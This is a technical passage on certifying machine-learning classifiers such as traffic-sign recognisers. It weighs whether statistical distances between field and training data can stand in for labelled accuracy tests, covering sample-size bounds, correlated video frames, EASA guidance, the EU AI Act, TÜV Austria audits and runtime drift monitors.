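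Suppose a trial in Austria yields 120 pictures of signs, and that they are independent draws from the driving that the certificate is to cover. Without labels, the carmaker can compute the ECDF of one feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, and compare it with the German one. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits how far such a curve strays from the true one. With n independent values, the probability that the largest vertical gap exceeds ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% gives

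ε = √(ln 40 / (2n))

For n = 120 the margin is about 0.124, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for this pixel may be wrong by up to that much at 95% confidence, even if the carmaker knows the German curve exactly.

Chance also pushes the computed distance upwards. If the pixel has the same distribution in both countries, the true distance is 0, but the distance computed from 120 pictures averages about 0.08. Subtracting that from 1 gives an estimated accuracy of 92%, even though the distribution is the same.

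If somebody labels the same 120 pictures, the measured accuracy is an average of ones and zeros, so Hoeffding's inequality gives it the same margin of 0.124. This margin applies directly to the accuracy, whereas the margin on the distance limits the accuracy only through the link premise. Even if we generously assume that accuracy never falls by more than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, a reference accuracy of 0.98 and a computed distance of 0 mean the carmaker could guarantee only 0.98 − 0.124, or 0.856.

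Hoeffding's inequality is also needlessly cautious for a classifier that makes few mistakes. A classifier with accuracy p gets all 120 pictures right with probability p¹²⁰, which is below 5% for every p under 0.975. The exact one-sided 95% lower limit on accuracy after 120 correct answers is therefore about 0.975. One mistake in the 120 lowers it to 0.961. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that this kind of confidence means software worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. The probability that this classifier meets the limit is a different quantity, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand.

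Comparing the two methods at equal sample sizes slightly understates the value of the distance, because unlabelled pictures are much easier to obtain. A million independent ones would shrink the margin to 0.0014. But the distance needs far more pictures. A margin of 0.01 around a single ECDF requires 18,445 unlabelled pictures, whereas 299 labelled pictures classified without a mistake are enough to show an accuracy above 99%.

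Real monitors also compare many curves at once. The traffic-sign version of SafeML has 2,700 features for each of 43 signs, with one curve per feature. With 120 pictures of one sign, up to 135 of these curves would on average fall outside the 0.124 margin by chance, and a margin that covers all of them together is about 0.22. If the 120 pictures are spread evenly over the 43 signs, there are fewer than three per sign, and even three pictures leave a margin of 0.78 around each curve. Labels don't help much with so few pictures, because three correct answers out of three show only that the accuracy on that sign is above 37%.

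### Distances between whole pictures

A Wasserstein distance computed on whole pictures would detect changes in how features combine, which a feature-by-feature comparison misses, but the number of pictures it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Fournier and Guillin (2013) show in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* that, for distributions without too many extreme values, the average distance between a sample of N points and its source shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/2) in one dimension and N^(−1/d) in d dimensions, for d of three or more. The second rate is the best possible for data spread smoothly over all d dimensions.

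The reason is that samples leave gaps. If a d-dimensional cube is divided into N equal cells and N points are scattered over it at random, about 37% of the cells will be empty. The probability that belongs in each empty cell has to be moved roughly the width of a cell, N^(−1/d), to reach the nearest point. Ignoring constants, the error with a million points is 0.001 in one dimension but 0.25 in ten. Halving the error takes four times as many points in one dimension and 1,024 times as many in ten. For pictures with 2,700 pixel values, the multiplier has 813 digits. Measured accuracy does not have this problem, because each labelled picture contributes only a right or wrong answer, however many pixels it has.

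Pictures of signs have fewer than 2,700 effective dimensions because neighbouring pixels vary together. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove that the convergence rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels. They also show that the distance can converge quickly for small samples and much more slowly for large ones, so an engineer who extrapolates from a small experiment may overestimate how much a larger sample will improve the estimate.

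Engineers can lower the dimension by compressing each picture into a few numbers, but the distance then reflects only the information they keep. If they keep only average brightness, two countries whose signs have different drawings but similar brightness look identical. The classifier's own features are a more sensible choice, and Deng and Zheng used them with some success. However, if the network gives an unfamiliar Austrian pictogram the same features as a German sign with another meaning, it will misread the pictogram, and a distance between features will not distinguish the picture from an ordinary example of the German sign.

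### Frames from the same drive

All these margins assume independent pictures, but successive video frames are not independent. At 30 frames a second, 120 frames cover four seconds and may show a single sign. Suppose they show ten signs in 12 frames each, and the classifier gets either all the frames of a sign right or all of them wrong. Then 120 correct answers count as only ten independent tests, and the lower limit on accuracy falls from 0.975 to 0.741. If the 12 frames of each sign are practically identical, the margin around an ECDF grows from 0.124 to 0.43 for the same reason. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) lists duplicates and pictures from the same source among the causes of dependence in classifier tests, and warns that 2,000 dependent observations can hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

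Salako and Zhao describe clustering with two numbers: x, the probability of failure on any one test, and λ, the probability that another failure follows a failure. The chance that n tests in a row show no failure is

(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n−1)

For independent tests, λ equals x and the expression becomes (1 − x)ⁿ. A classifier that is wrong 1% of the time has just under a 5% chance of passing 299 such tests in a row. If λ is 0.9, so that errors come in runs of ten on average, that chance rises to 73%, and it takes almost 3,000 tests to bring it back below 5%.

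More failure-free testing doesn't always help an assessor who doubts that test results are independent. Salako and Muhammad calculated the lowest confidence that such an assessor could justify, and found that it rises at first as successes accumulate, then falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures can also come from a long stretch of easy conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that assuming independence sometimes barely changes the assessment and sometimes changes it far too much to ignore.

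A cautious tester can count each sign, or even each drive, as one observation. Fournier and Guillin extend their rates for distances to some sequences whose dependence fades with time, but dependence has little time to fade in four seconds of video.

### Conditions that the sample misses

Even independent pictures can come from the wrong conditions, as in the earlier example of a sample taken only in July. SafeML's buffer may hold only a few minutes of driving, and a more precise distance estimate still describes only those minutes. Sampling from the whole year helps, but a condition that affects 1% of pictures will still be absent from about 30% of samples of 120 independent pictures.

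A labelled test set can be unrepresentative in the same way. For example, 120 correct answers in July do not support any limit on the accuracy in January. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, write that test cases for any software must be statistically representative of the inputs in use, and that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in a different one. A method that converts a distance into an accuracy attempts to make that prediction.

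A tester needs an *operational profile*, a description of which inputs and conditions occur in use and how often. Zhao points out that the tester can then examine failure-prone cases more often than they occur and correct for this by reweighting. For example, if 1% of pictures in use show snow, a team could label 500 snowy pictures and 500 clear ones, then weight the snowy results at 1% and the clear ones at 99%. That gives a far better estimate of accuracy in snow than 1,000 random pictures, about ten of which would show snow. The correction is only as good as the profile, and collecting more pictures with the wrong mix does not fix an error in the profile.

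Unlabelled data have an advantage here because cars can record them all year in every region. A large collection can show that 3% of the pictures contain snow, rather than the 1% given in the profile, provided that a person or a program can recognise the snow.

### A sign that the classifier always misreads

Suppose one sign makes up 1% of the inputs, and the classifier gets it wrong every time but makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy is 99%, so a certifier who asked for 99% would have to accept it, even if the sign were "no entry". Random testing may also miss the problem, because the measured accuracy is 100% if none of the 120 pictures shows the sign.

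Labels at least let engineers look for such a failure. They can tabulate the correct signs against the classifier's answers, count how often it mistakes a 60 km/h sign for an 80 km/h sign, and judge how severe each confusion is. They can also search specifically for pictures of the rare sign. Showing an accuracy above 99% on that sign takes 299 labelled pictures of it, all classified correctly, and a random sample would need nearly 30,000 pictures to include that many.

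A single distance for the whole sample does not separate errors by class. SafeML computes a distance for each predicted sign, but this helps only to a limited extent. If the classifier always mistakes a sign that makes up 1% of inputs for one that makes up 5%, the misclassified pictures form a sixth of the group predicted to be the more common sign, and can raise its Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from 0 to at most 0.17. In a buffer of 120 pictures, that group has about seven members, and the margin for seven is 0.51, which is larger than any distance this error could cause.

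A requirement can include the severity of failures. Zhao's example of a well-formed claim, for a customer-service chatbot, is that failures at or above a stated severity occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations, with 95% confidence. A tester could just barely support this claim with 120 independent and representative conversations in which a reviewer found no such failure. The same form would suit a sign classifier, with dangerous confusions between signs in place of bad advice.

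Knowing the type of each error also changes how much confidence an assessor can draw from test results. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who distinguishes needless interventions from missed ones, and makes the most cautious assumptions the evidence permits, needs about 10 trillion further successes to regain 95% confidence in the overall failure rate. An assessor who only counts failures needs roughly a thousandth as many.

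The accuracy a classifier needs depends on the system around it. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from a safety target for a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The system is allowed to fail to confirm a sign in at most one taxi operation in 5,000. It examines 12 images and confirms the sign if a neural network detects it in at least six. If the images are independent, the system meets the target when the network misses the sign in at most about 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to derive a sample size of 26,393 independent images.

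A network that is right on only 90% of images can be good enough for a target of one failure in 5,000 sequences, but this calculation depends heavily on errors being independent from image to image. With a 10% miss rate and independent errors, the system would fail about once in 20,000 sequences. If glare or dirt made the network miss the sign in all 12 images whenever it missed it in one, the system would fail once in ten sequences, 500 times as often as the target allows. Labelled sequences would distinguish between these cases, but accuracy per image does not, whether it is measured or estimated from a statistical distance.

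### Failure rates too low to test

Some errors are tolerable only if they are very rare. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs n independent trials without an error, where 0.9999ⁿ is at most 0.05. That gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

If one error occurs, the tester needs about 47,400 trials in all. Collecting that many pictures of signs is a large but feasible task. By comparison, estimating the ECDF of a single pixel to within 1 in 10,000 requires about 184 million independent pictures, and would still give the engineer only a distance.

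Aviation has far stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose permitted probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure must be about 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. If the system processes ten inputs a second, the permitted failure rate per input is about 3 in 10¹⁵.

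Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by reasoning from the assessor's beliefs. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should expect an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours. To justify an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, that person would have to watch it run that long without failure. An assessor can claim more after a shorter test only by starting with strong beliefs, which need their own evidence, such as a simple design or experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining these sources of evidence helps but still falls far short of the strictest targets.

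They returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and stressed that they had not set a numerical limit that holds for every system. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt was whether the simulation and the procedure for judging each answer could be trusted. Simulated pictures for a sign classifier come with labels, so judging its answers is easy, but the certifier has to ask whether the pictures resemble Austrian roads.

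Distance estimates cannot support a stricter accuracy target than labelled tests can. Any guaranteed accuracy in the field starts from the reference accuracy measured in those tests, and the allowance for distance can only lower it. If the tests can support only an error rate below 1 in 10,000, adding a distance estimate cannot support a rate of one in a billion. Since neither kind of evidence is enough for the strictest targets, meeting them depends on the design of the whole system, for example on independent sensors or a safe response when the classifier is wrong.

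### From scores to a probability of failure

Engineers can get more information from a small labelled test by making assumptions about how a classifier produces its answers. In *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023) do this for classifiers that choose between two classes by whether a computed score is above or below zero. The result is a probability of *failure on demand*, the chance that a component fails when the system calls on it. Engineers can use this probability in a safety analysis as they would for a valve or a relay.

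The method treats each class separately, so it keeps the two kinds of error apart. Suppose the scores for one class follow a normal distribution with mean μ above zero and standard deviation σ. The classifier fails when a score falls below zero, which has probability Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The engineers estimate μ and σ from labelled test cases. They then replace the estimates with a pessimistic mean and a pessimistic standard deviation, which have probabilities γ and η of not being pessimistic enough. If Φ* is the failure probability under the pessimistic values, the estimated upper bound is

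Φ* · (1 − γ)(1 − η) + γ + η − γη

The last three terms cover the cases where a pessimistic value was not pessimistic enough, all of which count as certain failures. Smaller values of γ and η reduce these terms but raise Φ*, so the engineers search for the combination with the lowest total.

Günther and Liggesmeyer applied the method to a dataset of breast tumours. For malignant tumours, whose scores passed a test for normality, the measured error rate was 0.83%, which corresponds to one error in 120 cases. The method gave an upper bound of 6.4%. The ordinary 95% limit for one error in 120 is lower, at 3.9%, and requires no assumption about the scores, so the method offered no advantage here.

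The method can give a much lower bound on the error rate than counting errors does when the scores lie far from the threshold. If 120 test scores had a mean five standard deviations above the threshold, the bound would be about 0.03%, whereas 120 correct answers alone give an upper limit of 2.5%. But the improvement depends on assuming that the normal curve still holds five standard deviations from the mean, where 120 cases provide no data. The scores for the benign tumours were not normally distributed, and the formula's basic estimate of the error rate was 3.0%, although the classifier had misclassified 4.5% of them. Günther and Liggesmeyer call the method's bound unreliable for that class and do not specify how close to normal the scores have to be.

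## What certification schemes ask for

European aviation guidance and the audit catalogue of TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, both call for performance measured on labelled data. Both allow statistical distances, but only for checking data and detecting changes. An accuracy estimated from a distance would not meet either set of requirements.

### Labelled tests in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its expectations in the concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 covers systems that assist people, such as the camera system described earlier that warns pilots of a "no entry" sign. Level 2 covers systems that act automatically while a human oversees them. The paper is guidance, not law. It lists objectives for applicants and, for many of these, "anticipated means of compliance", which are the methods EASA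 expects applicants to use to meet them.

An applicant has to divide its data into three sets. The model learns from the training set, engineers use the validation set to choose between versions, and they keep the test set for the final evaluation. In safety-related applications, the test set must share no data point with the other two. Ideally it consists of real data, with synthetic data for cases such as flight at or beyond an aircraft's limits. The applicant evaluates the trained model on the test set and uses the measured performance in the safety assessment. The engineers repeat the evaluation after converting the model into the version that will run on the aircraft.

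EASA expects the applicant to label every item in the test set, even for unsupervised learning, in which a model is trained to find patterns in unlabelled data. An accuracy estimated from unlabelled pictures therefore could not replace the evaluation on the test set. An applicant might propose a means of compliance that EASA did not anticipate, but it would still have to use the test set, because the objective itself requires it.

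A distance has a better chance under another objective. EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a model may perform in operation than in development. Its example uses the VC dimension d, the largest number of data points that a family of models can label in every possible way. With n training examples and an accepted failure probability δ, the gap between the two error rates stays below

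√((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

For a network with a VC dimension of one million, trained on a million pictures, this bound allows the error rate to rise by 83 percentage points. Lowering that limit to one point would take about 124 billion pictures. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, and points to bounds that come from a large test set instead. An applicant could try offering a distance-based bound, such as Rosenfeld and Garg's. But EASA also wants the applicant to verify the bound on the test set, which would still require labels.

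### Distances as a check on the data

EASA suggests the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for checking whether a data set is representative, meaning that it is an independent sample from the right distribution. The test can compare simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or image brightness with the distribution they should have. For images, EASA warns that looking only at such quantities "might be too shallow", since nobody can list every possible background. SafeML's feature-by-feature comparison has a similar weakness.

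EASA also describes a more general approach, which uses a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. This probability must be high for data sets from that distribution and low for others. Engineers can check both conditions without labels. A distance between whole pictures could be the basis of such a function if the function met both conditions.

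Applicants should settle the requirements for a technique before they choose one, so that they don't justify a result after the fact. SafeML's estimates for the poor classifier on XOR differ widely between distance measures, so a manufacturer that chose the measure after seeing the estimates could report the most favourable one.

The data must also be complete, meaning they cover the declared operating conditions. One way to check this is to divide the range of each operating parameter into intervals and count the data points in every combination. Six parameters with ten intervals each give a million combinations, more than most test sets could fill. For measuring performance, EASA asks for coverage of all pairs of parameters, which here means 1,500 combinations of intervals. A classifier that fails only when three conditions coincide, such as a worn sign in low sun on a wet taxiway, could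 still pass.

EASA calls these checks "a prerequisite" for ensuring performance on unseen data. They establish that the labelled test is worth running.

### A second airport

The closest parallel in EASA's guidance to the car crossing into Austria is a function approved for one airport that is to be used at another. The applicant has to collect, label and check data that cover the differences, derive generalisation bounds again and repeat the performance evaluation. The guidance has no exemption for airports whose pictures look alike. If the same model moves to a new computing platform, EASA expects only new tests on that platform, with no new data collection or labelling.

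A distance could help at an earlier stage. Before reusing a trained model, an applicant has to assess whether the old and new operating conditions are compatible, and comparing unlabelled pictures from both airports would be relevant to that. But a company that buys a ready-made model may not have its training data, and without it, the company can't calculate how far the new pictures are from the training pictures. It can still build a labelled test set, and EASA expects it to do so.

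### From guidance to rules

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and opened a three-month consultation (AIN, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the EU's AI Act and hopes to extend to more areas of aviation. According to EASA, the wider rulemaking task includes amending all the related certification specifications.

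In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, which adds advanced automation and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. EASA took comments on it until 12 August. When EASA (2026) summarised its work for a conference of aviation authorities that September, it still listed both documents as proposals. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* refers to the first issue of EASA's guidance.

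In the conference paper, EASA suggests questions an authority could ask an applicant. Some concern the evidence for approval, such as how the applicant selected and labelled its data and verified that the model performs well enough. Others concern the period after approval, including how the operator will detect falling performance and data drift. EASA doesn't mention statistical distances or label-free accuracy estimates in the paper, so it neither recommends nor excludes them as a way of detecting drift.

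One proposal in the paper could make an accuracy estimate harder to use. EASA thinks an organisation should have to qualify an AI-based tool, with a rigour that matches the risk, if it relies on the tool's output in a safety-related activity and nobody verifies that output independently. Some accuracy estimators, including Deng and Zheng's better one, are themselves neural networks. A manufacturer that used such an estimator because it had no field labels could not independently check the estimates, so it would have to show that the estimator was reliable, presumably with labelled data from other shifts.

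### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. High-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products, must meet strict requirements. Article 15 covers their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and a conformity assessment must establish that a system complies.

Under the EU AI Act, how to demonstrate accuracy depends largely on technical standards. In *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) describe the Act as giving only broad guidelines. In September 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still working out the details, and there was no detailed scheme for conformity assessment. The European Commission has asked the two bodies for standards on ten subjects, including accuracy. Article 10 covers the representativeness of training, validation and test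 data, but Schweighofer and colleagues note that nobody has defined exactly what this means for high-dimensional data such as images.

Which systems count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act was still under discussion in 2026. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* reports that the Commission took comments on its draft until 23 June. The Commission wanted a consistent interpretation before the obligations for such systems took effect.

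### The case for random labelled tests

While the Act was still a draft, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, criticised it for demanding a great deal of documentation and no testable level of quality. They wanted every conformity assessment to rest on three elements:

1. a definition of the application domain that is precise enough for someone to draw random samples from it
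2. minimum performance requirements that follow from an analysis of the risks
3. a statistical test of those requirements on independent samples from the domain

Nessler and colleagues base their argument on how engineers build these systems. A programmer writes ordinary software with a clear goal in mind and can sometimes prove that it is correct. A deep network is produced by optimising millions or billions of parameters, and small changes in the settings can lead to a very different network. It may handle three or four inputs correctly and fail on another that lies between them. Since nobody can derive its behaviour in advance, the only way to find out how often it fails is to test it on random cases from the domain and count the failures. They compare this to randomised trials of medical drugs.

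The count is valid only if no information about the test cases has reached the training process, either through the data or through what the engineers know. They reject fixed test sets for certification because developers would eventually tune their models to them. EASA similarly warns that engineers who revise a model after a disappointing test may need a new test set. If fixed test sets are ruled out, SafeML's results on a public benchmark of German traffic signs could not certify a sign classifier, even though the benchmark has labels.

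Nessler and colleagues also reject the idea that representative training data guarantee a good model. Some training examples influence the result more than others, so a network may classify some kinds of input badly even if the training set contained them in the right proportions. They are addressing regulators who want to prescribe what a training set contains, but their argument also applies to statistical distances. Field data can be very close to the training data, and the network may still classify both badly.

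They accept that large random samples can be expensive. Developers may use some synthetic data, or test critical situations more often than they occur and adjust the results, if they can justify this mathematically for the application. Random tests also don't measure resistance to deliberate attacks. They describe distribution shift as an unsolved problem for certification. A random test in Germany supports a claim about Germany, and they offer no cheaper way to support the same claim about Austria than another random test there.

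Nessler and colleagues overstate their position when they write that a trustworthy AI system differs from a careless one "exclusively" in how precisely its developers defined the domain and whether they tested on it. EASA also asks for evidence on stability, robustness and explainability. This evidence is needed because random tests can't demonstrate the very low failure rates that some aircraft systems require. Nessler and colleagues rank human oversight, logging and security as important, but below statistical testing. They also have a commercial interest, though it doesn't weaken the statistical argument. Doms was in charge of AI services at TÜV Austria, which sells audits based on this approach.

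Defining the domain is a more serious difficulty. No formula describes "driving in Austria", so the definition has to be in words, which people can read differently. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reports the view that "representativeness" has too many meanings for anyone to assess it precisely. For unstructured data such as images, the white paper leaves an expert to judge whether the sample is relevant. Schweighofer and colleagues partly concede the point. They define the domain as what an "average informed user" would understand by the description, an idea borrowed from how courts treat product labels and advertising. An auditor therefore needs some judgement before applying the statistics. Using a distance instead would not avoid this problem, because the field sample used to estimate the distance has to represent the same loosely defined domain.

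### The TÜV Austria catalogue

TÜV Austria and the Johannes Kepler University Linz began developing an audit catalogue in 2019, and TÜV Austria's auditors have since applied it to AI systems in production. Schweighofer and colleagues, including Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, describe the current version. The scheme is private and has no accreditation. Its certificate confirms that a system meets the catalogue's requirements but does not count as the conformity assessment under the AI Act. Schweighofer and colleagues expect their approach to satisfy the coming standards.

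The developer has to describe the system's intended use, the technical requirements for its inputs, and a procedure for drawing test samples that an outsider could repeat. The procedure matters because it determines what an accuracy figure means. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches on metal parts in a factory where 80% are blue and 20% are red. On a random sample, a system that is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one has an accuracy of 80%. If the sample contains equal numbers of each colour, an accuracy of 80% means the system is right about at least 60% of the red parts.

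The auditor then tests whether the result could be due to chance. Suppose the requirement is an accuracy above 90% and the classifier gets 94% of the test cases right. If its true accuracy were exactly 90%, it would do at least this well in 11.7% of samples of 100 cases, so 100 cases are not enough at the usual 5% level. With 200 cases the probability is 3.2%, and the classifier passes. The auditor cannot apply this test to an accuracy of 94% estimated from a statistical distance, because the test requires a count of correct answers.

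Under the catalogue, an auditor testing several requirements should limit the overall chance of a false pass. A common method is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, but with 43 signs, each would need a much stricter test and more labelled pictures. This correction is stricter than necessary if the auditor grants the certificate only when every sign passes, because testing each sign at 5% already gives a classifier that is inadequate on one sign at most a 5% chance of passing, however many other signs there are. The correction is useful when the auditor approves signs one at a time.

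Several of the mistakes that the auditors have found in practice would be familiar to the maker of a sign classifier:

- Developers trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but meant it for use across Europe.
- They imitated certain operating conditions with image filters and never recorded the real conditions.
- They put frames from the same video into both the training and the test data.
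- They reported accuracy alone, without looking at the different kinds of error.

After certification, the operator has to monitor the system. Schweighofer and colleagues prefer to monitor its performance directly, but they accept monitoring the inputs as "an indicator" when labels are slow and expensive to get. One method they recommend uses a neural network to reduce each input to a few features, then applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each feature. If the tests show a shift, the operator checks the system on a current labelled sample to find out whether the shift is harmful.

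They justify this with the total variation bound for inputs alone, which holds under covariate shift. The distance only limits the decrease in performance, as the village example showed, although they write that it "determines the performance decrease". The recommended tests also don't measure the total variation distance, so an operator could not use their results with the bound to calculate a guaranteed accuracy.

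The catalogue doesn't need such a figure, because the labelled sample gives the accuracy. A gap remains for concept shift, as with the motorway sign. Schweighofer and colleagues list failing to detect concept shift as a common mistake, but an operator who collects labels only when the inputs trigger an alarm would never collect them in this case.

The guarantee lapses if the operator retrains the model, because the statistical tests apply only to the version the auditor tested. EASA similarly does not currently accept systems that continue to learn in use.

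### The citation in DIN SPEC 92005

SafeML's developers write in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* that DIN SPEC 92005, the "German Industry Standard" for uncertainty in machine learning, has cited the method. In *Q-SafeML*, Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos (2025) make a slightly stronger claim, calling it one of the few techniques that such standards cite. Both papers mention the citation in a single sentence, without quoting the passage or naming a requirement that SafeML would meet.

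A DIN SPEC ranks below a full DIN standard, and the German standards institute can publish one without the broad consensus that a standard needs. It isn't a law, so a manufacturer has to follow it only if a law, a contract or a certifier requires it.

A citation shows that the document's drafters knew of SafeML and thought it worth mentioning. They might have cited it as an example, as related research or as a method with known limits. For a certifier to accept a distance as evidence of accuracy, a scheme would have to specify which distance to compute, on what data, how to convert it into an accuracy estimate and how much error to tolerate. SafeML's developers don't claim this much for it. Dunn and colleagues, who adapted SafeML to quantum computing, describe their aim as "improved transparency and early risk detection" rather than formal correctness.

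The table compares the two possible uses of a distance across the schemes and proposals.

| Scheme or proposal | Status | Distance in place of measured accuracy | Distance as a check on coverage or drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance, Issue 02 | Guidance, not binding | Not sufficient, because the evaluation uses a labelled test set | Suggested for simple features when checking representativeness |
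| EASA conference paper, September 2026 | Advice to aviation authorities | Silent | Asks how operators detect drift, silent on the method |
| EU AI Act | Law, applying in stages | Depends on technical standards | Covers representativeness, without an exact definition for images |
| Position of Nessler and colleagues | Proposal to regulators | Not sufficient, because it requires counted results on random samples | Names no method and calls distribution shift unsolved |
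| TÜV Austria catalogue | Private scheme without accreditation | Not sufficient, for the same reason | Accepted as a warning, with a labelled check to follow |

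## Using distance as a monitor during operation

TÜV Austria's catalogue allows a distance to be used as a warning that a certified system may need a new labelled check. A runtime monitor could use the same kind of warning while a car is driving, triggering a fallback when the distance for the last few seconds of images crosses a threshold. The manufacturer then claims only that the monitor detects when the classifier has left its approved conditions. This claim doesn't require converting a distance into an accuracy, but the manufacturer must still support it with separate evidence.

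### From a change to a safe response

The monitor prevents an accident only if a dangerous change triggers an alarm, the alarm comes in time, and the fallback works. If 95% of dangerous changes trigger an alarm, 90% of those alarms come in time, and the fallback works after 90% of the timely alarms, the monitor protects the car from only about 77% of dangerous changes.

The *detection rate* is the share of unacceptable situations that trigger an alarm. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable situations that trigger one, and the *delay* is the time from the start of the change to the alarm. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but also lowers the detection rate and tends to lengthen the delay.

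A false-alarm rate that looks small can be intolerable in a car. A monitor that checks a new batch of pictures every four seconds makes 900 decisions an hour, so a rate of 5% means 45 false alarms an hour. If one batch in 1,000 is unacceptable and the monitor detects 90% of those, fewer than 2% of its alarms are real, and most drivers would soon ignore it.

Delay matters because a car at 100 km/h travels 111 metres in four seconds. In their traffic-sign study, Aslansefat and colleagues assume that the driver has enough time to decide, and they acknowledge that their method may be unusable where time is short. They also warn that the method may handle a sudden shift in the data poorly because it collects images in a buffer.

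A short drive also rarely resembles the reference data, even in ordinary conditions. Suppose a third of the reference pictures show night scenes, all darker than any daytime picture. Four seconds of night driving would then have a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of about 0.67 from the reference data for brightness, although the certificate covers driving at night. Engineers would have to set the threshold above that distance or compare night pictures only with the night pictures in the reference data.

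### Choosing a batch size and a threshold

SafeML leaves the buffer size and the thresholds to its users. In 2022, Farhad and colleagues proposed a systematic way to choose them and tried it on the simulated driving styles described earlier.

Farhad and colleagues chose the batch size by *power analysis*, which calculates how many samples a test needs to have a given chance of detecting a difference of a certain size. For example, comparing two means at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference takes about 16/d² samples in each group, where d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. This gives 64 samples for d = 0.5 and about 400 for d = 0.2. They measured d between their training and test data and repeated the analysis for each driving style. The largest result was 91 samples. They multiplied it by 1.3 as a safety margin and settled on 120, which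 is four seconds of simulation at 30 frames a second.

120 samples are enough to detect a difference of the measured size only if the samples are independent, and consecutive frames are not. Detecting a subtler change requires more samples.

The researchers used labelled test data to set the threshold. They measured how far the misclassified samples lay from a subset of the training data. For the classifier used in the main test, the average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.083 for misclassified samples and 0.019 for correctly classified ones. The researchers took the distance of the misclassified samples as the initial threshold, then raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and recorded how the detection and false-alarm rates changed.

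A batch counted as bad if the classifier got all 120 samples wrong, and as acceptable if it got 96 right, an accuracy of 0.8. For the moderate driving style, a suitable threshold was found for every distance except Kolmogorov-Smirnov. For the dangerous style, the trade-off between detection and false alarms was "exceptionally worse". A working monitor would be most useful for this style, because the simulated driver exceeds the speed limit by 30%, ignores every traffic sign and keeps no distance from other cars. Two other simulated towns gave similar results.

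The test leaves out every accuracy between 0 and 0.8, where many real failures would lie. A simple calculation suggests that the monitor would work poorly in this range. Suppose the correctly classified samples match the reference data exactly and the misclassified ones are at a distance D from it. If a share w of a batch is misclassified, the batch's Kolmogorov-Smirnov or Wasserstein distance is wD. With a threshold of D, a batch that is half misclassified reaches only half the threshold, and apart from chance, only a completely misclassified batch reaches all of it. Farhad and colleagues started from roughly this threshold and then raised it.

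Their test on German traffic signs was more encouraging. The network made too few mistakes to study, so they left one sign out of its training, which lowered its accuracy from 99.7% to 97.5%. Distances computed from the network's last layer then completely separated the correct classifications from the incorrect ones. Most of the incorrect ones were of the omitted sign, so the result is good evidence that a distance can detect a new sign, but weaker evidence about familiar signs in bad weather.

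### P-values and a continuous score

SafeML II, the traffic-sign version of the method, is meant to separate real differences from chance. For each distance, the software redraws samples at random 1,000 times, as if the two sources did not differ, and counts how often the redrawn distance is at least as large as the observed one. If this happens 30 times, the p-value is 0.03. Aslansefat and colleagues keep only distances with a p-value below 0.05. In their comparison, the Wasserstein distance followed changes in accuracy only after this filtering.

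The filter removes noise, but it can also remove real differences. The buffer holds only 15 images, so a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance has to reach about 0.34 to be significant at the 5% level, and the software would usually discard a real distance of 0.2.

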